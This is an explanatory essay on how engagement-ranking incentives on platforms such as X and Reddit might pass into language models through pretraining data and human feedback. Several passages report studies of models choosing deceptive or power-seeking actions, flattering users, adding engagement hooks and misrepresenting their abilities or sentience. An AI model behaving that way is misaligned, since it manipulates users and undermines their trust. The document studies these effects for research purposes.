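# How platform incentives pass into AI models through pretraining data and human feedback

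## Background: how platforms rank text and how language models are trained

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of existing writing, and its developer then adjusts it using people's judgements of its answers. Online platforms supply much of the writing and some of the judgements. A platform here means any service that hosts text or conversations and decides what to show, reward or keep, such as Reddit, X or a chatbot app. Most platforms reward engagement, meaning measured activity such as likes, replies, shares, time spent and return visits. Their rules for ranking, voting and payment create a platform incentive, which means they reward some ways of writing more than others, whether or not anyone planned it. Researchers want to know whether models trained on this material adopt the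 rewarded ways of writing.

### How an engagement-ranked feed works

Twitter (X since 2023) receives far more posts than anyone could read. In 2023 Twitter put the figure at roughly 500 million tweets a day, from which its software had to pick the handful at the top of each user's "For You" feed. The software gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A model trained on past behaviour then estimates, for each candidate, the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. Each probability gets a weight, and the weighted probabilities add up to a score:

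$$\text{score}(u,p)=\sum_k w_k \cdot P(\text{user } u \text{ takes action } k \text{ on post } p)$$

Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. When Twitter released its weights in 2023, it became the first major social media platform to publish such a formula, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* This type of formula is standard across the industry. X still uses it, with a predictor built on Grok, its own language model.

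The weights strongly affect which posts rank highest. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the revised 2023 values as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. In an invented example, a user has a 10% chance of liking one post, a 1% chance of retweeting it and a 0.2% chance of replying, so its score is 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.027 = 0.087. For a second post the chances are 3%, 0.5% and 2%, so its score is 0.015 + 0.005 + 0.27 = 0.29. The second post scores more than three times as high, although the user is less than a third as likely to like it.

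JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of X's more recent code, points out that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions, and that a rare action needs a large weight to have any influence on the total. Giving a reply 27 times the weight of a like therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Twitter valued one reply as much as 27 likes. Still, people at the company choose these weights and change them often. In the file that Twitter first published, a reply had 27 times the weight of a retweet, as CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* reported, and the revision halved that. The code that X released in August 2026 has about sixty predicted actions, and by JOPR's reading it gives a reply ten times the weight of a like.

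*Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) argues that platforms care about engagement mainly as a means to retention, that is, to users coming back. In the experiments it reviews, people with engagement-ranked feeds typically show 1–9% higher long-term daily use and 10–99% more time spent than people with chronological feeds. Engagement data is also plentiful and easy to collect. But engagement records a reader's immediate reaction, which is a better guide to the quality of a joke than to that of a factual claim. For example, honest publishers choose their most clickable headline from among the true ones, while dishonest publishers choose from all possible headlines, so the most clicked headlines will be false more often than the average one. Platforms know about this problem and partly correct for it. When YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising watch time in 2012, it lost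 clicks in the short run but gained retention in the long run.

Cunningham also observes that when platforms have asked users directly about abusive, sexual or hyper-partisan material, the answers have often been fairly positive. People therefore do want some of what feeds promote, contrary to the usual complaint.

Reddit-style voting instead ranks posts using a score, which is a post's upvotes minus its downvotes. In the ranking code that Reddit kept public until 2017, the "hot" order came from the base-10 logarithm of that score plus the time of posting, measured in units of 12.5 hours. The first ten net votes therefore counted for as much as the next ninety, and a post needed ten times the net votes to stay level with one that appeared 12.5 hours later. This order involved no prediction and was the same for every reader, though Reddit has since added personalised ranking on top of it.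 A vote is also more deliberate than a pause or an angry reply, and it can be negative. An annoyed reader whose reply would raise a post on X can push it down on Reddit. Voting rewards the approval of whoever is in that community, especially early on. The score is shown publicly next to the text, so anyone assembling a training corpus can use it as a filter.

### What engagement ranking promotes

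Angry posts may get more engagement because a platform's ranking promotes them or because people follow angry accounts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an audit of Twitter whose hypotheses and analysis they registered in advance. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. The extension hid the page and recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in shuffled order. Because the chronological tweets already reflect each user's choice of whom to follow, any difference between the two sets comes from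 the ranking.

The differences were moderate. They are given here in standard deviations (SD), a measure of the normal spread among the chronological tweets. Tweets chosen by the ranking expressed more anger (0.47 SD), partisanship (0.24 SD) and animosity towards the opposing political side, or out-group (0.24 SD). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. In an earlier version of the paper, 62% of the political tweets chosen by the ranking expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed, and 46% contained out-group animosity, compared with 38%. Readers felt worse about their political opponents after the ranked tweets (−0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (0.08 SD). The ranked tweets also made them angrier, but a little happier too.

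For each tweet, the researchers also asked users whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. This meas​ures stated preference (what people say they want) rather than revealed preference (what their behaviour suggests they want). Users rated ranked tweets very slightly higher than chronological ones overall (0.06 SD), but rated ranked political tweets lower than chronological political ones (−0.18 SD). The result supports the claim that the ranking picked political tweets that users said they wanted less than those in a chronological feed, but not the broader claim that people dislike their ranked feeds. Twitter's internal tests had nevertheless found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site.

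Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated by whether that person wanted to see them, scoring "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and kept the top ten. Compared with Twitter's own ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, less partisanship and less out-group animosity. But almost all of the political improvement came from dropping tweets by the reader's opponents and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side barely changed. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely avoided this. The re-ranking was exploratory, outside the registered plan, and used a tiny pool of tweets, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had already selected. Ranking by what people say they want removes some of what engagement ranking adds, but it may also show them fewer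 opposing views.

The audit's volunteers were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the data cover only two weeks. Milli and colleagues note that if people learn to write what the ranking rewards, the chronological feed will already contain more of it, so comparing the feeds will understate the ranking's influence. This change in what people write may be the most important effect for language models, because a training corpus consists of what people wrote, regardless of who saw it.

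A newer study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), examines the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024, after Twitter became X. A language model fine-tuned on human annotations labelled the values each post expressed, from a standard psychological list of 19 that includes tradition, caring and tolerance. The researchers used rank correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite orderings) to 1 (the same ordering), to compare these labels with the values users professed. Posts from followed accounts matched users' values fairly well (0.30), but the values that the "For You" ranking promoted among those posts correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was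 slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that people reply to posts in order to object and that the ranking gives replies a heavy weight, so objecting to a post brings more posts like it. Users liked and reposted things that agreed with their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, while replies showed almost no agreement for Republicans (0.06) and slight disagreement for Democrats (−0.07). The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Replies made up 6.8% of the recorded engagement, or about 65 of the 961 labelled events from 149 people. The study is observational, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. They also did not measure outrage, although press coverage often used the word. The word comes from an interview in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), in which Epstein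 described a feedback loop of "outrage baiting".

The best support for the reply mechanism comes from X itself. In a comment that 404 Media added to its story, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said that predicted replies had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait. He said X had since boosted the reply prediction for friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Later changes may go further. Peter Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* reports that X's December 2026 code includes labels that remove reply points from posts that fish for replies, though one switch is missing from the public code and he could not confirm that the rule is live. Because platform incentives change over time, text from 2023 and text from 2026 were written under different rules, even on the same site.

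### How developers train a language model

The first and largest stage is pretraining. A developer gathers a corpus of web pages, books, computer code and forum threads, often trillions of words long, and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Training minimises the average of $-\log P(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far})$ over the corpus. This formula doesn't measure whether a passage is true, kind or well argued. A style that makes up more of the corpus has more influence on the model.

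A pretrained model continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or may add more questions, as a web page might. The remaining training stages, together called post-training, turn the model into an assistant. OpenAI described the classic sequence of these stages in 2022 for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and most developers still use some version of it.

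Supervised fine-tuning comes next. People or a stronger model write sample requests with good answers, and the developer continues next-token training on these examples so that the model learns the form of a helpful reply.

Comparing two answers is quicker and cheaper than writing a good sample answer, so the developer has the model produce two or more answers to the same request and asks someone which is better. The resulting preference data contain the request, the preferred answer and the rejected one, but usually no reason for the choice. The judges may be paid raters, visitors to a public comparison site or ordinary users of an app. Some developers also use another AI model as a judge.

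These comparisons are too few to cover everything a model might write. The developer therefore trains a second network, the reward model, to give a score $r$ to any answer. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons and which also resembles the rating system in chess. It takes the chance that answer A beats answer B to be the logistic function of their score difference:

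$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen over B. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score leaves the chances unchanged. Training adjusts the reward model until these predicted chances fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

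The formula can also be used to calculate the score gap from the judges' choices. If judges choose a flattering answer over a plain one 60 times out of 100, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 in favour of the flattering answer. The gap would be the same if they had chosen that answer because it was more accurate. A reward model can learn to distinguish flattery from accuracy in the text, but how much each raises or lowers the score depends on the judges' choices.

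In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to new requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}[r(\text{answer})]-\beta \cdot D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new model}\,\|\,\text{fine-tuned model})$$

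Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalises that difference. When $\beta$ is low, training optimises strongly for the reward, and a small bias in the ratings can become a large bias in behaviour. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train on the preference pairs directly. Developers also do a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding, where the score doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

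A reward model works much like the predictor behind a feed, since both learn from people's reactions to score text that those people have not yet seen. X uses the scores to rank existing posts, while reinforcement learning uses them to update the language model that wrote the text.

Platform data can enter training through the text corpus or through feedback. Ranking influences the corpus indirectly. A feed ranks unpopular posts low but doesn't delete them, so a developer who copies a whole site collects them along with the popular ones. The platform's incentive affects the corpus to the extent that authors have adapted their writing to it, or that the developer uses votes and similar signals to choose what to keep. Feedback is a more direct route. A developer can turn forum upvotes into preference pairs, collect public votes on model answers, or use the reactions of a chatbot's own users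 as a reward. In that last case, one company may run the platform, train the model and earn money from return visits, which makes the platform's incentive hard to separate from the developer's commercial aim.

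## What it would mean for a model to absorb a platform's incentive

A model absorbs a platform's incentive if training lastingly shifts its default behaviour in the direction the platform rewards. Default behaviour is what the model does when neither the user nor the developer's instructions call for a particular style. Almost any large language model can write a clickbait headline on request, because its pretraining corpus contains many of them, but this ability alone does not show that it has absorbed the incentive. The harder question is whether its writing drifts towards clickbait when nobody has asked for it.

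### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest claim is imitation, meaning that the model can produce platform-style text when asked. A stronger claim, and the first that counts as absorption, is that the model's default has shifted, so that a plain request for a summary produces angrier, more flattering or more teasing text than it otherwise would have. The strongest claim is engagement-seeking, meaning that the model acts to raise engagement as if that were a goal, using whatever works on the person it is talking to.

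In ordinary use, a model whose default style has shifted can look like one that seeks engagement, but the two behave differently when that style stops keeping users engaged. If a user makes it clear that flattery drives her away, for example, a model that flatters by default will tend to keep flattering her, while an engagement-seeking model will switch to bluntness.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, imitating a platform's content adds a character the model can simulate, while absorbing the platform's incentive changes the Assistant. The paper also argues that each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer. Training a model to slip insecure code into its answers can make it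 hostile in unrelated conversations, but the same training doesn't have this effect if the request explicitly asks for insecure code. Training on requested clickbait should therefore change the Assistant less than training on unrequested clickbait. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant accounts for all of a model's behaviour, but engagement-seeking could be a trait of the Assistant either way.

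### The argument through pretraining text

The case for absorption from text has five premises:

1. Platforms reward attention more than they reward what users would endorse.
2. Those rewards change what people write and what stays online.
3. Developers carry that selection into their training corpora.
4. Training on the resulting text moves a model's defaults in the same direction.
5. The change survives post-training.

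The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33%.

**Platforms reward attention over endorsement.** The main objection is that users often like what feeds promote, as Cunningham found. There is also some doubt about which traits attract attention. In *The clickbait paradox* (2026), Vijaykumar showed 203 adults mock social media posts, and they said they were less likely to like, comment on or share those in a clickbait style. But they were predicting their own behaviour, and the usual complaint about clickbait is that people click on things they wouldn't defend. A better objection comes from an experiment that Cunningham reviews. When Meta gave some users chronological feeds for three months in 2020, the political share of what they saw rose by 15% on Facebook and 5% on Instagram,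 so Meta's ranking had been showing them less political content. The premise has to be argued separately for each platform and trait, using data on both users' behaviour and their considered judgement of the same items. Milli and colleagues collected such data for Twitter.

**Rewards change what people write.** People were sensational and quarrelsome long before feeds existed, so platforms may only display habits that writers already had. *Algorithmic Cultivation* (2026) gives quasi-experimental evidence that users' language converges on the language of a feed they keep reading, beyond any influence from the particular people they talk to. This gives the claim some support, but picking up a feed's vocabulary is different from learning what earns attention. Srinivasan (2023) tested the effect of rewards more directly, using over two billion Reddit posts from 2005 to 2022. He compares how people's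 output changes after one of their posts reaches the top fifth for upvotes with how it changes after a post that doesn't. Reddit users are mostly anonymous, so money and fame interfere less with the comparison. His study is designed to measure how much people produce, but an argument about language models also depends on whether rewards change how people write.

A widely read post gains extra weight in a training corpus only if people copy or imitate it or the developer selects for popularity. A forum comment, *Could we make LLMs more likely to be benevolent*, skips this step when it argues that gloomy writing about AI spreads further than hopeful writing and so biases the corpus. Developers also remove a lot of low-quality text. The missing evidence is provenance records, which would show where text came from and what selection it passed through. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) notes that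 even the share of social media text in modern training mixtures is hard to estimate, because companies often keep the mixtures secret.

Training can change how a model behaves by default, although a model can also learn to predict what angry people write without becoming angry itself. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested a related concern by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that differed only in its text about AI. The models were then given scenarios in which an AI assistant must choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving people or seeking power. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about badly behaved AI systems, at about 1% of the training data, raised it to 51%, while adding the same amount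 about well-behaved systems lowered it to 9%.

So pretraining text can change a model's defaults, but the harmful effect did not extend to questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents. On those questions, the rate was 40% with or without the bad examples, while the good examples still cut it to 6%. The documents also described AI systems directly. An angry political post mostly gives information about angry people, so it should have less effect on how the Assistant behaves. A closer test would replace popular posts with unpopular ones on the same topics and measure the model's answers to neutral requests.

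**The change survives post-training.** Tice and colleagues put all their models through identical fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. This is good evidence that pretraining can have lasting effects. But the model pretrained with bad examples also ended up better behaved than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. If that holds for platform text too, pretraining on a corpus full of ragebait could make it easier to train a model not to produce ragebait. The premise therefore needs its own test, with the bad text in pretraining followed by realistic post-training.

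### The argument through feedback

The parallel argument for feedback starts from people's reactions to answers instead of their writing. Through votes, clicks or return visits, people favour some answers over others that they would endorse on reflection. A platform's rules influence those reactions or determine which ones are recorded. The developer turns the records into preference data or a reward, and training moves the model towards the favoured answers. The new behaviour then carries over to conversations outside the setting that supplied the feedback. This case is easier to make than the one for text because no author has to change a writing habit.

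Each step is still open to challenge. Someone who picks the warmer answer may really want warmth, which researchers could check by asking again later or seeing whether the advice worked. The same person might have voted the same way on any site, in which case the platform's rules had no effect. To test this, researchers could show identical answers under two voting designs, for instance with and without a visible running score. A developer may also dilute the votes with expert ratings and written rules, so researchers would need to compare models trained with and without the platform's records. They would also need to test requests unlike those that people rated to find out whether the behaviour carries over.

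A less obvious objection is that reward models don't only reflect the votes. A reward model normally starts as a pretrained language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that it keeps some of that model's leanings. They had ten reward models score every word in their vocabularies as a reply to prompts such as one asking for the greatest thing ever. Those built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement and freedom. When the researchers trained their own reward models on identical preference data, the gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off. Roughly 100,000 preference pairs mostly removed the difference between Gemma and Llama, but didn't remove the difference between either of them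 and Alibaba's Qwen.

*Using cognitive models to reveal value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that the choice of base model and pretraining data had persistent effects on how models weigh being informative against being polite, compared with the choice of feedback data or training method. One-word answers are a crude measure, and Christian and colleagues' own reward models were small, with two or three billion parameters. Still, if a reward model favours flattery, either the votes or the base model could be the cause. To show that the votes are responsible, a researcher has to change them and keep the base model the same.

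### Human liking and the developer's own metric

The same behaviour could also appear without any platform incentive. People tend to like agreement and praise wherever they meet them, so any method that collects reactions may pick up this preference. Even a well-meaning developer can then go wrong. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, illustrates this with a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A host who wants only to please refills the bowl, but can't tell from how much the guest ate whether the guest will be delighted or was hoping someone would take the crisps away.

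Their mathematical model replaces the host with a platform that cares only about its users' welfare but sees only how long they stay. A user goes through items one by one. Her deliberate side gets an average value $v$ from each item and gives up $W$, the value of doing something else. After each item, there is a probability $q$ that she still wants more. Her impulsive side has a probability $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness, of carrying her on to the next item before she considers leaving. Items she views after she has had enough are worth nothing to her and still cost $W$. If she uses the platform at all, the expected values are:

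$$\text{session length}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p} \qquad \text{welfare}=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

Suppose $v=3$, $W=1$ and $q=0.5$, with no moreishness. The user views 2 items on average and her welfare is 4. Content that stays worthwhile for longer ($q=0.75$) doubles the session to 4 items and raises her welfare to 8. Moreish content ($p=2/3$, with $q$ back at 0.5) also doubles the session to 4 items, but cuts her welfare to 2. The platform can't tell from session length alone which change it has made. If it keeps raising $p$, sessions reach 6 items at $p=0.8$, where her welfare is zero. Past that point she quits, even though engagement had risen at every step until then.

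Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for the user, the engaging content must either be more moreish or keep the user longer while giving less value per item. Their example of low value per item is a string of poor tutorial videos where one short video would have done. A chatbot that spreads one answer over four turns also gives little value per turn. Engagement is a fairly safe guide to what is best for the user when none of the content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. The 2022 version of the paper suggests using surveys to find out which situation a platform is in. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

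This model is theoretical, not a measurement, and it rests on the judgement that people's real wishes are the ones they hold on reflection. Still, it shows that a platform incentive doesn't require bad motives. The well-meaning platform in the model has one because its rules reward long sessions, whatever its owners hope for. Replacing session length with a better measure would help, but new owners would change nothing. The case is different if people sincerely prefer flattering answers, even on reflection, because a survey will then reward flattery too.

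The other rival source is the developer's use of a commercial metric, such as subscriptions or return visits, to decide which version of a model to release. According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, OpenAI released an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o in 2025 because of positive test results, and later called the decision a mistake. New voting rules on Reddit or X wouldn't have changed that decision.

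### The counterfactual test

To separate the platform's incentive from other influences on a model, researchers can change the platform's reward rule, hold the authors, topics and training procedure fixed, and see whether the model changes. If its default behavior shifts toward what the rule rewards, it has absorbed some of the incentive. If it is equally flattering under every rule, people's general liking for flattery or the developer's own choices are better explanations.

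Holding the authors fixed means using the same people, who may still write differently under a new rule. Researchers can separate this from the effect of selection. Let $B(w,s)$ be the model's measured default behaviour when people write under rule $w$ and the developer selects text using scores from rule $s$. Changing from rule 0 to rule 1 then has a total effect of

$$B(1,1)-B(0,0)=\underbrace{[B(1,0)-B(0,0)]}_{\text{changed writing}}+\underbrace{[B(1,1)-B(1,0)]}_{\text{changed selection}}$$

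An experiment that filters existing posts by popularity measures only a selection effect. It misses any effect that years of chasing likes had on how people wrote those posts.

Comparing existing platforms is easier but doesn't meet the test's conditions. *The Politics Attention Makes* (2026) trained models to predict likes and shares on X, Bluesky and Mastodon from a post's text, after adjusting for follower counts and time of posting. Its results describe what earns attention on each platform, but can't separate the effect of the ranking algorithm from those of the audience, the site's features and the community's norms. A language model trained on X might differ from one trained on Mastodon for any of these reasons.

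### Hard cases

A model that writes clickbait only on request has only learned to imitate it. But behaviour rewarded in one setting can spread to others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces an odd habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to training for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. The rewards applied only when that personality was switched on, yet the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. A developer who rewards clickbait in a headline-writing tool should therefore also check for it in the model's ordinary answers.

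A model that ends its answers with an unrequested hook has a default that favours engagement. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an engagement hook as any tactic that goes beyond the user's request to prolong the chat, bring the user back or build emotional dependence. In March 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced an update to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". The phrase sounds like a viral headline, but a hook like this could come from web text, users' ratings or a product decision, and the hook alone doesn't show which.

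Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the developer's decisions matter a lot. They tested 26 models on nine kinds of undesirable social behaviour, including hooks, flattery and posing as human. In 19 months, the violation rate of xAI's Grok models fell from 67.3%, the highest of all, to 13.8%, the lowest, while models from DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed around 60%. The web as a whole is unlikely to have changed that much in that time, so post-training is the more likely cause. These rates cover all nine behaviours, not just hooks, and the researchers chose or rewrote the test messages to provoke violations, so ordinary conversations would contain fewer.

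When a developer selects models by the return rate of its own app, that commercial metric is the platform's reward rule. If selecting by some other measure would have produced a less clingy model, the released model has absorbed that app's incentive. This would not show that it had absorbed incentives from X or Reddit. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to worry about such selection. In chats from users who reported psychological harm, conversations continued more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, and they also ran longer after the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or sentience. The correlation doesn't prove that these messages kept users talking, because attached users may both draw out such messages and stay longer anyway.

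Text from a forum without votes may still carry a platform incentive. Many older message boards move a thread to the top whenever someone replies, which rewards provocation. A mailing list that delivers every message in order is a useful comparison because it comes much closer to having no ranking rule, though its members still compete for replies. If models trained on similar people's discussions of similar topics were equally combative whether the text came from the list or from X, X's ranking would be a poor explanation for the combativeness.

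## Popularity votes in the selection of pretraining text

Votes can affect a pretraining corpus by changing how people write and by guiding corpus builders in choosing which text to keep. Most of the evidence for both effects comes from Reddit.

### How votes change what people write

Srinivasan's Reddit study measured how much people post after a success. Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?*, also examined what they write, using 11 million posts from May to September 2020. The posts came from the 100 subreddits (Reddit communities) that gave out the most "gold", a paid award. Highly upvoted posts were those with scores in the top quarter for their subreddit that month, and comparison posts came from the bottom half. Within each subreddit, the researchers matched users who wrote posts with similar phrases and had similar posting rates, past scores,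 account ages and rates of removal by moderators. They then compared how each group's posting changed between the two weeks before the post and the two weeks after it.

Users whose posts were highly upvoted went on to get scores 57% higher than the comparison group's trend would predict. They also posted 2.2% more per day, and their rate of removals fell by 2.6%. Because Reddit scores vary widely, the 57% increase was a modest effect of 0.14 standard deviations. The effects on posting and removals were smaller still (0.04 and −0.02).

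For a training corpus, the change in the text itself matters more. Lambert and colleagues converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far an author's other posts were from the upvoted one. This distance should have shrunk if people copied their own successes, but it grew by a negligible 0.34%, or 0.01 standard deviations. However, the measure probably detects changes of subject better than changes of tone, so some authors may have become punchier or more confident without affecting it much. Two weeks is also a short time to learn a style. And some authors may already have been growing more popular for reasons the matching missed, which would explain the higher scores without any effect of votes.

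Going viral may influence users more than ordinary upvotes do. *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2026) cites work by Gurjar and colleagues on social media users whose posts suddenly went viral. Those users then posted more often, and their content became more similar to the viral post. Together, these studies give only moderate support to the idea that ordinary upvotes train people to write in a particular way.

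### What upvotes reward

Goyal and colleagues also estimated which features of a post earn votes, using the same months and subreddits. They compared popular posts with unpopular ones from the same subreddit and day, adjusting for the author's history and the hour of posting. The sample of about 813,000 posts had three unpopular posts for every popular one, so the baseline chance of being popular was 25%. The table converts some of their odds ratios into changes from that baseline.

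| One standard deviation more of | Odds ratio | Chance of being popular |
|---|---|---|
| Inviting broad discussion, as opposed to asking for specific help | 1.43 | 32% |
| Ease of reading | 1.40 | 32% |
| Positive emotion words | 1.04 | 26% |
| Tentative words such as "maybe" | 0.97 | 24% |
| Toxicity | 0.95 | 24% |
| Sentences that are questions | 0.71 | 19% |

Upvotes mostly went to clear posts that gave people something to talk about, and hostility slightly reduced a post's chances of becoming popular, so the pattern looks little like ragebait. The small penalty for tentative words is less welcome, since writers who are unsure of the facts ought to say so. The estimates hold only if nothing unmeasured affects both wording and popularity, which is doubtful because many posts also contain pictures. They are also averages over 100 subreddits, a few of which could reward hostility.

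Votes on comments follow a slightly different pattern from votes on posts. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) studied threads that mostly offered advice and support. They found that more toxic and more negative comments ranked higher within their threads, though the associations were tiny (0.011 and 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1). Voters also favoured formal writing over accounts of personal experience. The difference between posts and comments matters because corpus builders have used votes on both.

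### WebText and GPT-3's quality filter

OpenAI made votes a standard tool for building corpora in 2019 with WebText, the training corpus for GPT-2. Much of the text in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages and the obvious source, was unintelligible, and checking it by hand would have cost too much. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes how they instead collected every outbound link from Reddit with at least 3 karma (points from votes), which gave them 45 million links, and extracted the text of the linked pages. They then left out links created after December 2017, removed duplicates and all Wikipedia pages, and applied simple cleaning rules, which left about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

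OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes the karma rule as a rough sign that other users found a link interesting, "whether educational or funny". *WebText Background*, from the documentation of OpenWebText2, an open successor to WebText, calls Reddit "decentralized curation by design". But Reddit gives each new post one upvote automatically, so a link needed only a net two votes from other people.

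The votes also applied to links, so WebText consisted of pages that Reddit users recommended, not their conversations. A newspaper reporter whose article ended up in WebText was probably not writing for Reddit's voters. If Reddit's incentive influenced this corpus, it therefore did so mainly by affecting which pages were included, not how they were written.

OpenAI used votes both directly and indirectly to select training text for GPT-3. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), an expanded WebText held about 4% of the available tokens but supplied 22% of the training mix. The model went through WebText almost three times during training, but it went through less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text, which supplied another 60% of the mix.

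To filter Common Crawl, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish reference text, which included WebText, Wikipedia and books, from unfiltered web pages. The classifier gave each page a score $s$ between 0 and 1 for its resemblance to the reference text. OpenAI then compared the score with a random number, which amounts to keeping a page with probability

$$P(\text{keep})=(2-s)^{-\alpha}$$

where a higher $\alpha$ makes the filter stricter. OpenAI chose $\alpha=9$, so a page scoring 0.9 had a 42% chance of staying and a page scoring 0.5 had a 2.6% chance. The randomness let in a few pages unlike the reference text. In total, 82% of GPT-3's training mix was text that either came from upvoted links or had passed a test of resemblance to a collection that included them.

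*The Pile* (2021), an open corpus, relied more heavily on votes in training its Common Crawl classifier. The classifier's only reference text was OpenWebText2, a corpus of pages from upvoted Reddit links. *The Pile* set $\alpha$ to 3, which kept about 24% of pages.

### Whose writing the filter favours

OpenAI did not release its classifier, so Gururangan, Card and colleagues built a replica for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), using equal amounts of Wikipedia, books and an open copy of WebText. They used it to score 910,000 articles from student newspapers at 1,410 American high schools, and could link each article to census data about the school's area.

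The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated places, but each difference was small on its own. A one-percentage-point rise in a newspaper's average score was associated with a doubling of local home values, a quadrupling of school size, or an extra 17 percentage points of adults with degrees. All the school and area characteristics together explained 14% of the variation between newspapers.

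Subject matter had much larger effects. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered a piece's score by 5 points. The filter gave reliable and unreliable news outlets similar scores when Gururangan and colleagues ran it on about 17,600 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had rated.

Votes may partly explain why the filter favors politics. In the WebText copy, the most common sites included the BBC, the Guardian and the Washington Post, and links to news tended to come from busy subreddits such as r/politics and r/worldnews. Gururangan and colleagues also cite earlier research that viral articles tend to provoke awe, anger or anxiety. But two thirds of the replica's reference text came from Wikipedia and books, which readers' votes did not select. A filter trained on those alone might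 also favor long, impersonal articles about elections. The study shows that a quality filter favors some topics and social groups over others, but it does not show that Reddit's voters caused this.

### Upvoted explanations as a standard of quality

More recent corpora use votes differently. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project for comparing training corpora, includes a classifier that treats popular answers from the subreddit Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), where people ask for simple explanations of complicated things, as examples of good text. For each question, *DataComp-LM* kept the top-scoring answer if it scored at least 5 and the thread had at least three comments. If answers tied, it kept the longest.

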